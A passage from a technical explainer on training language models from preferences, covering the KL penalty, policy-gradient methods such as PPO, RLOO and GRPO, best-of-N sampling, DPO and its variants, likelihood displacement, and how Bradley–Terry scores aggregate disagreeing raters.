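KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the version here, usually called reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. Lambert notes that this penalizes the policy heavily for text to which the reference model gives little probability. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead would mainly penalize the policy for giving little probability to responses the reference model often produces. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimum for a family of penalties. The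 reference probability is still multiplied by a factor that increases with the score, but the increase need not be exponential. With a penalty that adds a chi-squared term to the KL divergence, large factors grow roughly in proportion to the score, so a response with a greatly inflated score gains less probability than under KL alone.

Nobody can compute the optimum directly for real text because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, an exact calculation requires knowing every available response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size they give for Llama 3, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score all of them to find $Z$. Even if $Z$ were known, the formula would give only the probability of a whole response, whereas a language model writes one token at a time. Finding the right probability for the first token would require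 summing over every possible continuation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids these sums by rearranging the formula, and reinforcement learning avoids them by sampling.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Reinforcement learning improves the policy in small steps. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change them to make response $y$ more likely. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over sampled responses:

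$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but its extra contribution averages to zero. The resulting procedure, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Each training step makes the sampled responses more likely in proportion to their rewards. This works even though the reward model doesn't indicate how to improve the text, because sampling produces some better responses by chance and training then makes them more frequent.

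In this form, the method is very noisy. Suppose the three responses had scores of 100, 101 and 102, which is possible because only the differences between scores are meaningful. Any response the policy wrote would get a push of about 100, and whether it was good or bad would barely change the size of the push. Making one response more likely makes the others less likely, so the pushes would mostly cancel over a huge number of samples, but a batch contains too few for that.

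The remedy is to subtract a baseline, $b$, from the reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The difference $R - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response is than the policy's usual one. With a baseline of 101, the three responses get pushes of −1, 0 and 1.

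The simplest baseline is a moving average of past rewards. It removes the overall level of the scores, but not differences between prompts. If the reward model scores every sonnet at about 5 and every explanation of the moon landing at about 0, training will push the policy towards even bad sonnets and away from even good explanations. A better baseline predicts the reward for each prompt, and the main algorithms differ largely in how they do this.

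### PPO

Writing responses is slow, so developers want more than one training step from each batch. After the first step, however, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio adjusts for how much more or less often the current policy would have chosen the token. If the ratio moves far from 1, the correction becomes unreliable and the updates can become destructively large. PPO therefore limits, or clips, the ratio and maximizes

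$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

averaged over tokens, where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and its advantage is positive. Training raises the probability until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, and the token gets no further push from this batch. If the advantage is negative, the push stops once the probability falls below 0.08.

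The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, the objective uses the unclipped ratio, so training still pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't guarantee that the probability stays within the limits.

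The clip limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, and that starting point resets with each batch. The KL penalty instead penalizes the policy for diverging from the frozen reference model throughout training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their runs, which suggests that the policy usually changes little between batches.

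For its baseline, PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value network, to predict the reward still to come from a partial response. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards received. Stiennon and colleagues made the value network the same size as the policy and started it from the reward model's weights. They kept its weights separate from the policy's because value network updates to shared weights could damage the pretrained policy early in training.

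The value network allows PPO to assign different advantages to different tokens. The reward at each token is its share of the KL penalty, and the final token also gets the reward model's score. Let $R_t$ be the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ the value network's prediction before it. The surprise at that token is

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method, adds up the surprises from that token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

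$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an explanation of the moon landing is going well and the value network predicts a score of 1. The policy then writes the wrong year, the prediction drops to 0.2, and the finished response scores 0.2. Ignoring the KL penalty, with $\lambda = 0$ only the wrong year gets an advantage of −0.8, and the other tokens get zero. With $\lambda = 1$, every token up to and including the year gets −0.8, because the final score was 0.8 below the prediction before each of them. A small $\lambda$ gives more precise credit if the value network is right, but passes the network's mistakes on to the policy. Setting $\lambda = 1$ relies on the actual score and is noisier.

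### Baselines from a group of responses

A value network is expensive, and the reward model scores only finished responses anyway. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to treat the whole response as one action. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

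Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the average gradient stays correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics and later used for DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

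Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $K - 1$ instead of $K$, and would get −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. Either way, the advantages for this group are proportional to RLOO's. The second-best response, with a reward of 3, has an advantage of 0 because the 6 raises the average to 3. If the best reward had been 4, RLOO would have given the second-best response an advantage of 0.67. A mistakenly high score for one response can therefore change the direction of the update for the others.

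The two methods differ more when rewards are close together. If the four rewards were 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, RLOO's largest advantage would be 0.13, while GRPO's would be 1.41, almost as large as in the first group. With a learned reward model, a difference of 0.1 may be little more than noise. With verifiable rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can help. If one of eight attempts at a math problem is correct, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct attempt when four succeed. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, avoids the bias toward prompts with little variation but learns less from hard problems that the policy has only just begun to solve, a trade-off Lambert describes.

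Both group methods cancel any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a prompt. They also give every token in a response the same advantage. If an explanation contains a wrong year and scores below the group's average, training makes its accurate sentences less likely too. To offset this, training has to rely on other responses that contain similar sentences without the mistake.

The standard version of GRPO has a length bias. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token in a 100-token response gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. This penalizes long, bad responses less per token than short ones, which can encourage rambling. Other implementations divide by the total number of tokens in the batch or by a fixed maximum length.

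PPO and RLOO subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO normally keeps it as a separate term in the loss.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy. The reference model generates $N$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so there is no β to choose and inflated gaps between scores have no effect.

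This selection still produces a new distribution over responses. The best of $N$ responses is no better than $y$ only if all $N$ are no better than $y$. In the three-response example, the reference model writes A with probability 0.5, and either A or B with probability 0.8. With four samples, best-of-N returns A with probability $0.5^4 = 0.06$, B with probability $0.8^4 - 0.5^4 = 0.35$, and C with the remaining 0.59. The average reward is 1.53 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.56. The optimal policy with the same KL divergence (β of about 0.72) has only a slightly higher average reward, 1.55.

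Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-N with the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive it, rank all possible responses from worst to best, and let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's probability that lies below a given response. If no single response has a noticeable share of the probability, $u$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and taking the best of $N$ multiplies the density at $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is then

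$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula is exact in this continuous case, where ties have zero probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact for language models too. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many samples the model draws, but the formula grows without limit. In the three-response example, the formula gives 0.64 for four samples, while the true value is 0.56.

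They also proved that the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for $N = 16$ samples is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long, open-ended responses, but it can be badly wrong for a yes-or-no question or when the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

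The formula gives 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 4.55 for 256. Quadrupling the number of samples eventually adds only about 1.4 nats, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference model. Lambert notes that PPO typically moves much further. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference model at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. This is 80% for four samples, because the fresh response is as likely as each of the four samples to be the best of the five.

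These figures depend on the direction of the comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $N - 1 - \log N$ for the KL divergence averaged over the reference model's responses, which is 12.2 nats for 16 samples. This bound is much larger because best-of-N almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the reference model often writes.

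Developers can also train on the selected responses, a method called rejection sampling. The policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, the reward model scores them, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one. The extra responses are therefore generated and scored during training rather than at every user request. Unlike RLOO, rejection sampling doesn't use the discarded responses to update the policy.

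### Costs and current use

In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert counts the models each method needs. Every method needs at least a policy and a reward model. The KL penalty adds a reference model, and PPO adds a value network, for a total of four.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference model | One or more per prompt |
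| REINFORCE with a moving average | Policy | Reward model, reference model | One or more per prompt |
| RLOO | Policy | Reward model, reference model | At least two per prompt |
| GRPO | Policy | Reward model, reference model | A group per prompt, often a large one |
| Rejection sampling | Policy | Reward model | Often 10 to 30 or more per prompt |
| Best-of-N | None | Reward model, reference model | N for every user request |

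The value network needs more memory than another frozen model of the same size, because training also requires storing gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The group methods save that memory but need several responses to each prompt (Ahmadian and colleagues used two or four). If the number of responses per batch is fixed, each batch therefore covers fewer prompts. Rejection sampling needs the least memory at any one time, because scoring and fine-tuning can happen separately.

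PPO was the standard algorithm in the years around ChatGPT's release. By late 2026, RLOO and other forms of REINFORCE had become common alternatives, and GRPO and its variants were especially popular for training on verifiable rewards, according to Lambert. Developers of the largest closed models publish too little to show which algorithms they use. Lambert also links best-of-N and related techniques to the "Pro" tiers of chatbots, which use extra computation on each answer.

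Two newer variants address problems with very large models. Some of these models activate only part of their network for each token, which makes the ratio between new and old token probabilities erratic. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate ratios with their geometric mean over the whole response. If three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8 and the advantage is positive, GRPO would clip the first, while GSPO would use the geometric mean of about 1.03 for all three. CISPO, which the developer MiniMax used for its M1 model, limits the ratio's effect on the size of the push but never reduces the push to zero. Rare tokens that begin a useful line of reasoning can therefore keep contributing to training even when their probabilities rise quickly past PPO's limit.

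Many systems now generate responses and train the policy on separate machines with different software. Even with identical weights, the two programs compute slightly different token probabilities, and the differences add up over thousands of tokens. Developers correct for this with another ratio, the training software's probability divided by the generating software's, and cap it so that no token counts too heavily. Open Instruct, an open-source training library, uses a cap of 2.

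The KL penalty is still the most popular restraint in RLHF, usually with a fixed β. Early systems often adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence. Many developers drop the penalty when they train on verifiable rewards, because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and because long training runs benefit from freedom to explore. Without the penalty, GRPO needs only one language model in memory, the policy.

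## Theory: supervised training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons with an ordinary supervised loss. It needs no separate reward model and generates no responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given any set of scores.

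### From the optimum to a loss

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the scores for which a policy would be optimal:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Write $d_\pi(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

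$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, d_{\pi^*}(y_w) - \beta\, d_{\pi^*}(y_l)\big)$$

The right side needs only probabilities that a language model can compute. DPO replaces the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\, d_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

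This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\, d_{\pi_\theta}$, the implicit reward, in place of the score. The earlier example with three responses confirms the identity at β = 1:

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum | Log of optimum / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

Each log-ratio is lower than the reward by log Z, which is 1.03. The log-ratios of A and C differ by 2, the same as their rewards, so the policy's own probabilities imply that raters prefer C to A 88% of the time.

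Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions. For any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from that function only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are weighted by β times the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong choice, so they shrink as the preferred response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's, as they do when training a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

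Developers often use public datasets that compare responses written by some other model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses in such a dataset and using the result as the reference model, so that the reference model more closely resembles the model that wrote the responses.

### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward have the same optimum if the comparisons cover the relevant responses and training finds the policy with the lowest loss. For that policy to be the best one by the raters' standards, their choices must also follow the Bradley–Terry model.

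If they don't, the two methods still reach the same policy, with the same error, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. For example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, and compare the pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and neither method moves away from the reference model.

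Gaps in the comparisons cause more trouble for DPO than for reinforcement learning. If raters compare only A with B, the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, with B 1.63 times as likely as A at β = 1, but C can have any probability. The policies (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), (0.38, 0.62, 0) and (0.004, 0.006, 0.99) all have the same loss. Reinforcement learning also relies on a guess at C's score, but it samples from the policy, so the KL penalty applies to the responses the policy produces.

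Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proved that the same derivation would have produced DPO's loss even if the original objective had penalized changes only to the responses in the dataset. The loss therefore cannot guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model on other responses.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stated this difference precisely in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO is guaranteed to approach the optimum only under global coverage, a condition that limits how many times more likely any policy could make a response than the reference model does. For text, this limit is above $10^{510}$ even if responses have only 100 tokens, because the reference model must spread its probability over all possible responses and some policy would always write the least likely one. Reinforcement learning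 needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because it controls that divergence directly. With DPO, the policy's divergence from the reference model can be infinite. They propose a hybrid, HyPO, that applies DPO's loss to the comparisons and samples new responses only to measure and penalize the divergence. These samples need no human judgments.

These theorems describe the worst case. A real language model uses the same weights for all responses, so comparisons of A and B also affect C, for better or worse.

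Shared weights also mean that the policy may be unable to represent the optimum. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a case in which DPO makes the policy worse even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In terms of the running example, suppose A, B and C start out equally likely and the policy has one adjustable number, θ, that sets their probabilities in the proportions $1 : e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta}$. Making B more likely than A then makes C, the best response, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, DPO at β = 1 fits the reward gap between them with θ close to 1. The probabilities become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

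A separate reward model could learn all three scores from the few remaining comparisons, and reinforcement learning would then move θ the other way. The result also depends on which pairs the raters compared most. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable numbers to the implicit rewards during training so that the rewards can fit the comparisons without distorting the policy.

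Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy to give the preferred response the higher probability. Suppose the reference model writes the worse of two responses 90% of the time and the better one 10%, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The optimal policy then writes the better response only 23% of the time. But the derivation never uses this condition, and reinforcement learning has the same 23% optimum. Their example is better read as a warning that a policy with a low DPO loss may still usually write the worse response, because a low loss shows only that the policy favors the better response more than the reference model does. Yang and colleagues add constraints that make the preferred response the more likely one.

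### Unanimous comparisons and IPO

If every rater prefers one response to another, widening the gap between the two responses' rewards always lowers the loss, as it does for a reward model. DPO widens the gap by driving the rejected response's probability toward zero. Strengthening the KL penalty with a larger β slows this change but has no effect on the final policy.

This is the normal case in practice, because most pairs get only one judgment, which is always unanimous. Even with three judgments per pair, raters who each favor the same response with probability 0.8 would all agree 52% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that any response that never wins a comparison gets zero probability under DPO. In a small dataset, this happens to nearly every rejected response.

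The usual two-stage method is less vulnerable to this. Developers regularize the reward model or stop its training early, so the reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty can counteract them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes losing this regularization as a practical drawback of removing the reward model. Early stopping also helps DPO, but the policy then depends on both β and when training stops.

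Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model's use of log-odds as the reward gap. Going from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning adds 0.41 to the gap, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the chance of winning itself, minus the KL penalty, so these two improvements are worth 0.1 and 0.009. The resulting loss sets a finite target for the gap between the two log-ratios:

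$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(d_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - d_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Widening the gap beyond $1/(2\beta)$ raises the loss again. For two responses that start out equally likely, a unanimous preference leads to these probabilities for the preferred one:

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

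Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three responses. When one response won both of its comparisons, DPO converged to always choosing it at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β grew. They left tests on language models to later work.

If raters disagree, minimizing IPO's average squared error gives a smaller gap, such as $0.3/\beta$ for an 80% preference instead of $0.5/\beta$. But with a single judgment per pair, the target is the same for a trivial improvement as for a vital one. The target can also be too small to correct the reference model. In the example where the better response starts at 10%, IPO at β = 1 reaches zero loss when it is at 15%. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the general condition for this.

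### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, and the gap can grow while both responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement when the preferred response's probability falls. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate it with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three responses and a single comparison, in which a rater prefers the second to the first. Two possible outcomes of training are:

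| | Reference model | With displacement | Without displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Preferred response | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Unseen response | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| DPO loss at β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both trained policies make the preferred response twice as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are equal. But the first policy usually writes something that no rater has seen. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO has the same weakness, because it also controls only the ratio between the two probabilities.

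Displacement is sometimes correct. In the running example, raters prefer B to A, but C is better than both, so B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29 at the true optimum for β = 1, and to 0.16 for β = 0.5. Song and colleagues argue that displacement is desirable when the data contain only mediocre responses and the model can generalize from them to better ones. Whether it does harm depends on which responses gain the probability.

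Razin and colleagues showed how DPO can shift probability to the opposite of what raters chose. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and scores the token by multiplying each number by the matching number in the model's hidden state, then adding the results. For one-token responses, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected one's. Suppose one number measures how negative a word is and another how casual. "No" might be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (−1, 1), which changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. Both negative answers score lower because "No" is less negative than "Never", so the step moves the hidden state away from negative words.

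Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of it moved to other spellings such as "yes", which is harmless.

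Their experiment on safety had a worse outcome. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training instead lowered the refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

A few tokens may cause most of the fall in probability. Im and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO typically changed a token's log-probability by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in a response often fell by about 10. One such fall alone makes the exact response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model's behavior has otherwise changed little. This helps explain why DPO often improves responses despite displacement.

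*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows how extreme displacement can be in a simplified model that ignores word order. If raters prefer "a short clear reply" to "a short vague reply", DPO there moves probability toward "clear clear clear clear", because "clear" is the only word that appears in the preferred reply but not in the other.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

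- **Adding an imitation term.** Developers can add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response to DPO's loss. DPOP, a variant, penalizes the policy only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The imitation term prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical case in which it doesn't prevent overoptimization and recommends adding a chi-squared penalty.
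- **Removing similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's hidden states were for the two responses. Training on only the 5% least similar pairs raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, and reports better results from a method that keeps them and trains in a planned order.
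- **Preserving the pair's total probability.** Im and colleagues penalize changes in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length. In the table above, this favors the policy without displacement.
- **Changing the divergence.** If $t$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, its contribution to the KL divergence is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 0.37$. A penalty that covers only the responses in the data therefore pulls them below their original probabilities. Pipano and colleagues replace this term with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when the probability hasn't changed.

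### Single labels, no reference model, fresh samples

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but users of a deployed chatbot usually see one and may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can use such data because it needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response (*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, 2024). KTO pushes the log-ratio of a good response above a common reference point, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence, and that of a bad response below it. This push weakens when the log-ratio is far from the reference point in either direction. A mislabeled example therefore does less damage than under DPO, which pushes hardest on confident errors, but the policy may also learn little from hard examples.

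SimPO removes the reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the preferred response must lead by a margin, which Im and colleagues write as $\beta\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \beta\gamma\right)\right]$$

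Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Without the averaging, long responses would start at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. For example, a 10-token response with a log-probability of −10 has a higher total than a 20-token response with −16, but a lower average (−1.0 against −0.8). SimPO saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need, but nothing in its loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so developers have to rely on small learning rates and short training.

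Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but collects new data during training. In each round, the current policy writes responses, a person or a model compares them, and DPO trains the policy on the results. The comparisons then cover what the policy currently writes, including any response that was missing from the earlier data and became more likely by mistake. But developers must again generate responses during training and keep collecting judgments, so many would still need a reward model or AI feedback.

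A cheaper option is to make better use of one round of human judgments. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) generate a large pool of responses and pay raters to compare only the most informative pairs. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far DPO's policy falls short of the optimum, and both bounds depend on which pairs the raters compare.

### Fine-tuning on selected responses

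The simplest supervised method is to fine-tune on the preferred response from each comparison and ignore the other. In the running example, if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare random pairs of responses from the reference model, the preferred response is A 35% of the time, B 34% and C 30%. A policy that reproduces these frequencies has an average reward of 0.95, up from 0.70. The improvement is limited because A is often compared with another copy of itself, and raters sometimes choose the worse response.

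With a reward model, the developer can use rejection sampling instead. One round with four samples per prompt trains the policy to reproduce best-of-4, which produces C 59% of the time. Repeating the process with the new policy gives the equivalent of best-of-16 and raises C's probability to 97%. Each round raises the probability of complete responses that the policy has written, so this method avoids DPO's form of displacement. But no β limits the total change, and errors in the reward model accumulate over the rounds.

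The developer can reintroduce β by fine-tuning on all of the reference model's samples, instead of only the best one, and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The policy with the lowest loss is then exactly the KL-penalized optimum. At β = 0.1, however, a response that scores one point higher gets 22,000 times the weight, so a handful of samples would determine nearly the whole update.

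## Theory: what one score cannot represent

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one hidden score, but raters can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Every rater here is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if nobody could tell the responses apart. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that predicted the actual rates would reach 0.64, and more data would not close that gap.

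Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have circular, or intransitive, preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that pooled preferences can be circular even if no individual's are.

### Fitting scores as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted scores mean when raters differ in ways the reward model can't see. They assume that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the scores can take any values. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

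$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The left side adds up how often response $a$ actually wins, and the right side grows with its score, so responses that win more often on average get higher scores. Ranking candidates by their average win rate is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

The Borda count can rank one response above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B loses to A 60% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70% and it gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% of them prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B, so the order of two responses can depend on which others the raters saw.

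This result may be reasonable, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But the scoring rewards dishonesty. If the larger group falsely ranked C above B, the averages would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the group's favorite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

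A score fitted to comparisons can favor a majority's mild preference over a minority's strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that when the chatbot mentions the grant, 80% of users find it a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then gains 3.2 units per user on average. But the comparisons show only that 80% of users prefer the response that leaves it out, so that response scores 1.39 higher. If the reference model mentions the grant half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 mentions it 6% of the time.

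The result would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 units to the minority, because a choice doesn't show how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores do give the right order when the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

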